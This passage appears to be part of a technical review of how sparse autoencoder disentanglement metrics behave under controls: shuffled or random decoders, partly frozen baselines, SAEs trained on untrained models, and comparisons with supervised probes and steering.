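Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use the metrics more cautiously. They repeatedly trained language models on text generated by their own previous versions, and compared the effect on SAEs with that of training on real text. They rely mainly on sparse probing and treat SCR and TPP as additional evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, SCR got worse in later generations, while the change in TPP switched sign between generations and layers. Gupte and colleagues say the metrics disagree because they capture different properties. The audit, which they do not cite, suggests that noise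 alone could make small changes in TPP switch sign, which would be a simpler explanation for the TPP result.

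## Do trained autoencoders beat broken, random and supervised alternatives?

A disentanglement score should fall when an experimenter damages an SAE so that its latents no longer correspond to anything in the model. If it doesn't, the score depends only on parts of the SAE that the damage didn't change. The same reasoning applies to an SAE with random parts, and to one trained on a model that has learned nothing.

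### Breaking the decoder

Chanin damaged the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents in two ways. In one version, he shuffled the decoder, so each latent kept its encoder pattern but got another latent's direction. A latent that fires on French might then add the direction for legal language. In the other, he randomized all the weights and set a single threshold so that about 125 latents fired per token, as in the original.

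| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Each score is the average of three runs. To save computing time, Chanin used fewer datasets for sparse probing, four of the eight class pairs for SCR, and 200 latents instead of 1,000 for automated interpretability. That is why the intact SAE has an SCR of 0.208 here and 0.287 in the full benchmark. The sae-probes score is higher here than the 0.806 in his full runs, and his description of the reduced set-up doesn't explain why. Chanin used the same set-up for all three SAEs, so the comparisons within each row are still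 valid.

Automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing use only the latents' values, which the encoder computes, so changing the decoder would not affect the scores. These metrics can show that a latent detects French, but not that editing it would change how the model processes French.

SCR and TPP depend on the decoder because zeroing a latent subtracts its value times its decoder direction from the activation. Suppose a "she" latent has a value of 3 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the gender probe. Zeroing it lowers the probe's score by 1.5. If shuffling the decoder gives it a direction with a dot product of 0.02, the score falls by only 0.06. The old "she" direction may now belong to a latent that fires on dates, and zeroing that latent changes the gender score on texts with dates, whether they are about a man or a woman.

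The RAVEL score probably collapses for a different reason. RAVEL runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back, and a shuffled decoder turns the activation for "Paris" into an unrelated vector. The model then has little chance of answering questions about Paris correctly. This would explain why the score is 0.29, far below the roughly 0.5 for an edit that changes nothing.

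The falls in SCR and RAVEL are clear, but the fall in TPP is less certain than the table suggests. Chanin considers it well outside the noise, but TPP fell by 0.042, and the intact SAE's score had a spread of 0.029. With only three runs per SAE, the difference would not be significant at the 95 per cent level in a t-test.

Shuffling the decoder also ruins reconstruction, which explained variance would detect just as well. The control therefore shows that SCR and RAVEL respond to a broken decoder, but not that they respond to mixed concepts when reconstruction is good, as a disentanglement metric should.

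A more precise control would deliberately mix concepts in a trained SAE while preserving its reconstruction. An experimenter could introduce a known amount of absorption between a general and a specific latent, as in the pig example. A good metric should fall as absorption increases. Chanin did not run such a test.

The random SAE shows how high some scores are when an SAE has learned nothing. On sparse probing, if guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, the intact SAE beats guessing by 0.358 and the random one by 0.244, about two-thirds as much. Random patterns still respond to the activation, and for almost any label, a few of the 16,000 will correlate with it. Chanin warns that someone could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

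Uninformative answers can also score well on automated interpretability. In the SAEBench version, a language model sees 14 texts, 10 chosen at random and 4 taken from texts that activate the latent. If the latent doesn't activate on the random texts, answering "no" for every text would be right for 10 of the 14, or 71 per cent. The random SAE's score of 0.694 is no better than that.

### Freezing parts at random values

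Korznikov and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with baselines that were only partly random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions that saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
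- Frozen encoder: the encoder patterns stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training seeds:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
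| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Half of the texts in this version of the test activate the latent, so random guessing would score 0.50 and the scores are not comparable with Chanin's. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

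Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on both tests. The frozen decoder came close on probing with one latent but scored only 0.554 on RAVEL. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL but fell behind on probing.

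Their significance tests also favour the trained SAEs more than the word "match" suggests. They made 30 comparisons per metric across two models, three layers and two SAE types. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing with one latent in 21, and on RAVEL in 20. They say about a quarter of the comparisons on the last two metrics were not significant, but their counts give 19 of 60, nearly a third. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

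Some of the ties on RAVEL are uninformative because the trained SAEs failed as well. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. The model may have already copied the facts about the city to a later token by these layers, so an edit at the city's name would come too late. The result at layer 12 still needs explaining, because the trained SAE scored well above 0.5 there.

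### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of pointing along a true feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Their argument is correct for exact alignment, but a latent can be useful without being exactly aligned with a feature.

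Training can give a direction a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction while leaving its similarity to its starting point at 0.8. If that component points along "in Japan", the latent's similarity to the true feature is about 0.6, compared with a typical chance overlap of 0.02. The remaining part, of length 0.8, is random.

Several such latents together can match the true feature much more closely than one can. Suppose 16 latents with equal values each have a component of 0.6 along "in Japan". Those components add up to 16 × 0.6 = 9.6, while the random parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about √16 × 0.8 = 3.2. The sum has a similarity of about 0.95 with the true feature. RAVEL's mask can copy any number of latents, so it can copy all 16.

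Tighter limits reduced the scores only slowly. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which leaves a learned component of at most 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and RAVEL to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues take the small drop in RAVEL as evidence that a high score isn't enough to establish that features are meaningful. They are right about single latents, because a high RAVEL score is possible when every latent's direction is mostly random. But the result doesn't show that random directions are enough for a high score, because the decoder with fully random directions scored only 0.554.

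Ordinary SAEs may also rely on small adjustments to random directions early in training. After 5 per cent of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against a final 0.86, although most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. Good reconstruction is therefore possible before the directions settle on features.

### Reconciling the two random baselines

Chanin's random SAE scored far below the trained one on every metric, while the baselines of Korznikov and colleagues came close to trained SAEs on some. The baselines differed mainly in how much they had learned. Chanin's had random weights in both the encoder and the decoder, and he adjusted only one threshold. Korznikov and colleagues trained at least one part of every baseline on 500 million tokens.

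Where the baselines share a random part, the two studies mostly agree:

| SAE | Encoder | Decoder | Sparse probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents, intact | Trained | Trained | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| 16,000 latents, random weights | Random | Random | 0.744 | 0.291 |
| 73,728 latents, fully trained | Trained | Trained | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| 73,728 latents, frozen encoder | Random | Trained | 0.731 | 0.641 |

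Sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, so the two SAEs with random encoders should score about the same, and they do (0.744 and 0.731). Each scores more than 0.11 below its trained counterpart. RAVEL does use the decoder, and training the decoder to fit the random encoder accounts for most of the difference between scores of 0.291 and 0.641. The SAEs differ in width and L0, and the studies used different numbers of probing datasets, so the probing scores may be this close partly by luck.

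The two studies are compatible because an SAE with nothing learned does badly, while one with half its parts learned can do quite well, especially on RAVEL. Anyone who reports a high score should compare it with both kinds of baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE type and examining the gap on each metric separately.

They did not run SCR or TPP on their baselines. Those metrics would probably distinguish a frozen decoder from a trained one more clearly than probing does. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a gender probe overlaps with it by only about 0.09, so zeroing ten or twenty latents would remove little of the gender signal. This prediction is based on geometry and needs experimental confirmation.

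### Autoencoders trained on an untrained model

Karvonen and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using 100 million tokens for each. One group of SAEs used the trained model, and the other used the same model with its initial random weights.

SAEs for the finished model did much better than SAEs for the untrained model on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability. On sparse probing, the untrained model's SAEs did about as well as, or worse than, direct probes on entries of the activation. But they scored higher on TPP than the finished model's SAEs, even though the untrained model had learned nothing about professions or products.

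Karvonen and colleagues caution against treating this as a flaw in TPP. The metric measures changes in probe accuracy on one model, and probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. On the sparse probing tasks, for example, a probe on the full activation was 94 per cent accurate for the finished model and 84 per cent accurate for the untrained one.

This is a good reason not to compare the two scores directly, but it doesn't explain why the untrained model's score is higher. The untrained model's accuracy can fall only 34 points, from 84 per cent to the level of guessing, compared with 44 points from 94 per cent for the trained model, so the untrained model should have the lower maximum score.

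The explanation also depends on weaker probes' answers being easier to change, which may be the case. Suppose a probe answers "dentist" when its score is above 0, and a dentist's biography scores 3 on the finished model's probe and 1 on the untrained model's. An ablation that lowers both scores by 1.5 changes only the untrained model's answer. At a small N, this effect could outweigh the lower maximum. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how far the probes' scores were from the threshold, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

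*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random copies scored nearly as well on automated interpretability as those for the trained models, and the gaps were smallest for the larger models. One explanation is that SAEs for untrained models learn latents for individual words.

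In their control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the word "dentist" looked different each time. The interpretability score fell almost to chance. This suggests that random weights with consistent embeddings scored well because much of the score comes from the identity of the words.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, at every layer. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts.

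Latents for individual words could produce a high TPP score. Ablating a latent for "dental" would greatly reduce the accuracy of the "dentist" probe but barely change that of the "accountant" probe. The trained model may instead represent professions through broader features, such as "medical" or "self-employed", that several probes share. In that case the untrained model's high score would be accurate, because its SAE does keep latents for different professions apart, but those latents would only separate words that were already separate in the input.

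The SCR result conflicts with this explanation, because latents for "she" and "he" should also make gender easy to remove from the untrained model, yet SCR was lower there. The margin and the word latents could both contribute to the TPP result. To separate their effects, one could divide each probe's drop by the largest possible drop and repeat the test without latents that fire on only a few tokens.

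A high TPP score doesn't show that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Tests that depend less on single words may show this better. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen, Wright and others found that SAEs extracted much more board structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

### Plain probes and simple steering

Random baselines give a floor for scores, and supervised methods show what is possible with labels. For detecting a known concept, the natural supervised alternative to an SAE is a logistic regression probe on the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such probes with probes on SAE latents. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression when training data was scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts.

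The size of the difference depends heavily on the dataset. On one dataset in Kantamneni and colleagues' list, every score is 0.991 or higher, so the methods can barely differ. On another, scores range from 0.551 to 0.856 depending on how the probe is built. Differences between methods' average scores across many datasets therefore come mostly from the harder ones.

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and others, is the main comparison for steering. Chanin reports that it found SAE steering inferior to prompting, which asks the model for the desired behaviour, and to difference-in-means. In difference-in-means, the steering direction is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. In a 2025 progress report, Google DeepMind's interpretability team agreed with both results on a probing task related to safety, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

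These results still stood in 2026. Chanin cites them as reasons to examine SAE metrics more closely, as do Korznikov and colleagues, and neither paper reports that they have been overturned. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks.

### Less useful does not mean entangled

An SAE could lose to supervised methods even if its latents separated concepts perfectly. Suppose a "nurse" latent never fires for anyone else but misses 5 per cent of nurses because its threshold is slightly too high. With equal numbers of nurses and others, its accuracy is 97.5 per cent. A plain probe might reach 99 per cent because it can use the whole activation and choose its own threshold.

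A supervised method can also win with a mixed direction. Suppose 90 per cent of the nurses in a dataset are women and 90 per cent of the professors are men. If the model represents gender and profession in separate directions, the difference in means between nurses and professors is

(nurse − professor) + 0.8 × (female − male).

Steering along this direction makes a text more about nursing and also more about women. A test that scores only the nursing content would not detect the side effect, and could rank this direction above a "nurse" latent that changes only the nursing content, but more weakly.

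In the biography experiments by Marks and colleagues, a supervised classifier mixed gender with the concept it was meant to detect, and switching off SAE latents repaired it. A classifier trained on balanced labels didn't need this repair, so the SAE was most useful when balanced labels were missing.

The probing result on test texts that differ from the training texts comes closest to a test of entanglement. A plain probe may have learned a cue that no longer holds in the new texts, and a latent that represents only the concept should then have an advantage. But an SAE probe also learns from the training texts. If gender predicts profession there, the probe can choose a latent that represents only gender and fail on the new texts for the same reason as the plain probe.

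A supervised comparison is evidence about entanglement only if it also measures the side effects of edits. RAVEL does this, and supervised directions score 0.87 on it, while trained SAEs score about 0.7. The model therefore allows more selective edits than the SAE latents provide, though poor reconstruction may explain part of the gap.
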